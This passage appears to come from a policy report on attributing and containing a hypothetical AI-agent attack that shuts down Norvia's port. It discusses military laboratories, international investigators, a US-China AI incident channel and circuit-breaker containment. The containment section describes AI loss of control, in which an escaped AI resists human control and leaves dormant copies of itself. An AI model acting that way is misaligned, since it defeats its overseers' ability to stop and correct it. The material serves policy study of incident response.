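### If the laboratory is military

Most of this would not work at a military laboratory. OpenAI wanted to reassure customers and regulators, and nine of its researchers spoke to the investigators in some depth. Military staff would need permission to speak, and Norvia could not tell whether they were reciting an agreed story. Kestria's army would probably admit only people it had cleared, usually Kestrians. An agent's instructions might list targets in other countries, and running the model again would show an outsider what the weapon can do.

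Reporting rules would not fill the gap. The EU's AI Act, for example, does not apply to systems used exclusively for military purposes. An army may also have no outside company like Irregular or Hugging Face whose records could confirm its account.

Kestria could still make concessions. It could shut the agent down while Norvia watched, hand over the means of detecting other copies, pay for the closure of the port and put the responsible officers on trial. None of this would prove that the closure was an accident, and China's response to the Belgrade bombing is a discouraging precedent. But if Kestria had attacked on purpose, it would be reluctant to take some of these steps, because giving away the means of detecting its agent would ruin the agent as a weapon.

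An inspector could also ask a military laboratory only whether the agent's instructions mentioned Norvia's port. The laboratory might let a neutral officer from a third country read enough to answer that. A "no" would not rule out a spoken order, but it would be stronger evidence than an ambassador's denial.

### International investigators

Some researchers would give the whole job to an international body. RAND's *Stateless Attribution* (2017), which Microsoft sponsored, proposed a consortium of technical experts, academics and lawyers that would investigate major cyberattacks at the victim's request and publish its findings. Governments would have no formal role, so that nobody could dismiss its conclusions as one state's propaganda. The international lawyers Yuval Shany and Michael Schmitt took up the idea in 2020 and thought such a body would be most useful to countries that cannot attribute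 attacks themselves and have no powerful ally to do it for them. The strongest cyber powers have less to gain from joining, since they already make their own attributions and would rather not reveal their methods.

No such body exists for cyberattacks, but two investigations of physical attacks show what one might achieve:

| Body | Who investigates | Main evidence | How the suspect resisted |
|---|---|---|---|
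| RAND's consortium (proposed) | Companies, academics and other experts, without governments | Data from victims and members | It could ignore requests |
| Investigation and Identification Team of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), created in 2018 | International officials | Samples, witnesses, satellite images, munition fragments | Syria refused to let the team in |
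| Joint investigation into Flight MH17, shot down over Ukraine in 2014 | Police and prosecutors from the Netherlands, Australia, Belgium, Malaysia and Ukraine | Wreckage, intercepted calls, photographs, witnesses | Russia denied involvement and did not hand over suspects |

The chemical weapons team reached a finding without the access that critics say a body like this would need. In April 2020 it reported reasonable grounds to believe that Syria's air force had dropped sarin and chlorine on the town of Ltamenah three years earlier. But a Kestrian refusal would hurt an AI inquiry far more than Syria's refusal hurt that one. A chemical attack leaves its best traces with the victims, whereas the best evidence of whether an AI agent was following orders is in the operator's logs. The membership RAND proposed looks better suited to AI than it did in 2017, because companies hold those logs. It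 also creates a conflict of interest, since OpenAI might have sat on the body that investigated the attack on Hugging Face.

A suspect with a powerful ally may be able to block an inquiry. Russia used its veto in the UN Security Council in 2015 to stop a tribunal on MH17, and again in 2017 to end an earlier team that had blamed Syria for chemical attacks. Other states then acted without the Council. Members of the OPCW created the new team by 82 votes to 24, and the Netherlands tried the MH17 suspects in its own courts. Norvia and its allies could do the same, but Kestria would then call the investigators partisan.

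Secrecy is easier to handle. The United States would not publish the satellite data behind its conclusions about MH17, but it gave the Dutch a written summary and let a Dutch counter-terrorism prosecutor examine the secret material the summary was based on. A similar arrangement would let Norvia's allies check its intelligence without Norvia making it public.

None of these investigations persuaded the accused. Russia still rejects the findings on MH17, and Syria's government rejected those on chemical weapons while Bashar al-Assad ruled. The findings did influence other governments, and in 2021 the OPCW's members suspended Syria's voting rights. An international finding might therefore help Norvia win support for sanctions, or help an innocent Kestria clear its name with governments other than Norvia's.

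The hardest objection to answer is slowness. The MH17 team took more than two years to report publicly that the missile launcher had come from Russia, and a Dutch court convicted three men only in November 2022, more than eight years after the crash. A small standing panel that had already agreed its rules with several laboratories might complete a narrow inspection in weeks, but that would still be too late for a decision due on Monday.

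### Calling the other capital

A direct line between governments is faster. *The U.S. and China Need an AI Incidents Hotline* (Ruhl, 2024) points to the line that Washington and Moscow opened in 1963. In June 1967, after Israeli forces mistakenly attacked the American ship USS Liberty, President Johnson used it to tell Moscow that aircraft leaving an American carrier were only going to investigate. The Soviets got the message before they had to guess the aircraft's purpose, and they could check it by watching where the aircraft went.

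China and the United States do not yet appear to have a working equivalent for AI. They held official talks on AI in May 2024 and then none for more than two years, according to *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* (Xiao, 2026). Presidents Trump and Xi agreed in May 2026 to resume talks. *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (Lim and Kok, 2026) describes a proposal that September for each side to notify the other of AI incidents that threaten national security. Days later, both governments agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents and to sign a memorandum on military crisis communications, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). But on 11 November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent still described the channel as under development, with no start date or explanation of how alerts would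 work, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Develop Direct Alert Channel for Superintelligence Incidents* (2026).

The channel would cover serious incidents involving each country's "superintelligence models". That wording seems to fit a model escaping from a laboratory, but it is less clear who would have to give notice if criminals in a third country were running a downloaded Chinese model.

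A channel would also work better if each government had to ask its laboratories to search their records before replying. Otherwise a government might pass on a denial that was sincere but wrong.

Norvia could use such a line to test a claim of accident by asking Kestria to shut the agent down at an agreed minute and watching whether the traffic stopped. If it stopped, Kestria would have shown that it could control the agent, but not that it had meant no harm. Norvia could then ask why Kestria had let the agent run for thirty hours.

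The rival may refuse to talk, or may not believe what it hears. In February 2023 China said a balloon drifting over the United States was a civilian weather craft that the wind had blown off course. The United States shot it down, and China's defence minister then declined a call from his American counterpart. American officials still believed the balloon was for spying, but some later told reporters that the wind might have carried it off its planned route. A conversation that week might have helped the two sides discuss whether China meant the balloon to be there separately from what it was for.

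In *How the OpenAI-Hugging Face Hack May Affect the Geopolitics of AI Governance*, Vinh Nguyen, who worked on American cyber discussions with China for more than a decade, told Hendrix (2026) that trust was low from the start and that the two sides probably would not agree to anything until a major incident forced them to. Godek and Elmgren are more hopeful in *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*. They propose regular meetings modelled on those the two militaries hold about encounters at sea, with agreed definitions, a notification procedure and a joint review after each incident. The review would help attribution most, because each government could compare what the other had told it with what later proved true.

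After Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen in November, Bessent said they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Either government would now find it more embarrassing to say that one of its military AI agents had acted alone, because it would be admitting that it had broken this promise.

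### What to do before the answer arrives

Even without knowing who sent the agent, Norvia can disconnect the scheduling system, cancel the contractor's password and look for other accounts the agent might have used. Hugging Face replaced stolen credentials before it knew that the intruder was OpenAI's. Norvia should copy the affected machines before it cleans them, because cleaning would destroy evidence it will need later.

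Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, argues that containment should work even when nobody can verify what is happening. For accidents, Gruetzemacher recommends circuit-breakers, automatic measures that are quick to reset, like those that halt trading when share prices plunge. Norvia's port could have one that cuts its outside connections and switches the cranes to paper records whenever a program starts deleting files in bulk. Each false alarm would delay ships by only an hour or two.

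Larger measures are harder to justify without knowing who or what is responsible. Shutting down a national network or the power supply could kill people in hospitals, and Gruetzemacher would reserve deliberate escalation for an AI that actively resists human control. Gruetzemacher also warns against lifting containment too early, because such an AI might leave dormant copies of itself behind. Norvia should therefore keep monitoring the port's network after the cranes restart. Somani and colleagues found no clear thresholds for when a loss of control should trigger an emergency response, so ministers should decide beforehand who can order each step.

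Punishment can usually wait, but waiting is risky if Kestria is attacking on purpose. Suppose Norvia thinks there is a 51% chance that it is and, if so, a 30% chance that it will strike again within a week. Waiting a week then carries about a 15% risk of a second Kestrian attack, while retaliating at once carries a 49% risk of hitting a country that did not attack Norvia. Isolating the port would make a second attack there less damaging, but Kestria could attack something else, such as the power grid. Criminals or an escaped agent might also strike again, but punishing Kestria would not stop them.

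Delay also makes allies lose interest, and voters may think that ministers are afraid. Norvia can reduce these problems by naming a date for its decision and telling Kestria privately what it expects by then, including the logs. The law on countermeasures sets no fixed deadline, so Norvia could still take them a month later if Kestria was responsible and had not repaired the damage. But a government that waits a month will struggle to argue that force in self-defence is still necessary.

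If ministers expect a second attack to kill people, a week may be too long to wait. They could disable the server the agent is using and leave the rest of Kestria's networks alone. That would interrupt the attack whoever was behind it, and if Kestria turned out to be innocent, Norvia would have to answer for damaging only one server.
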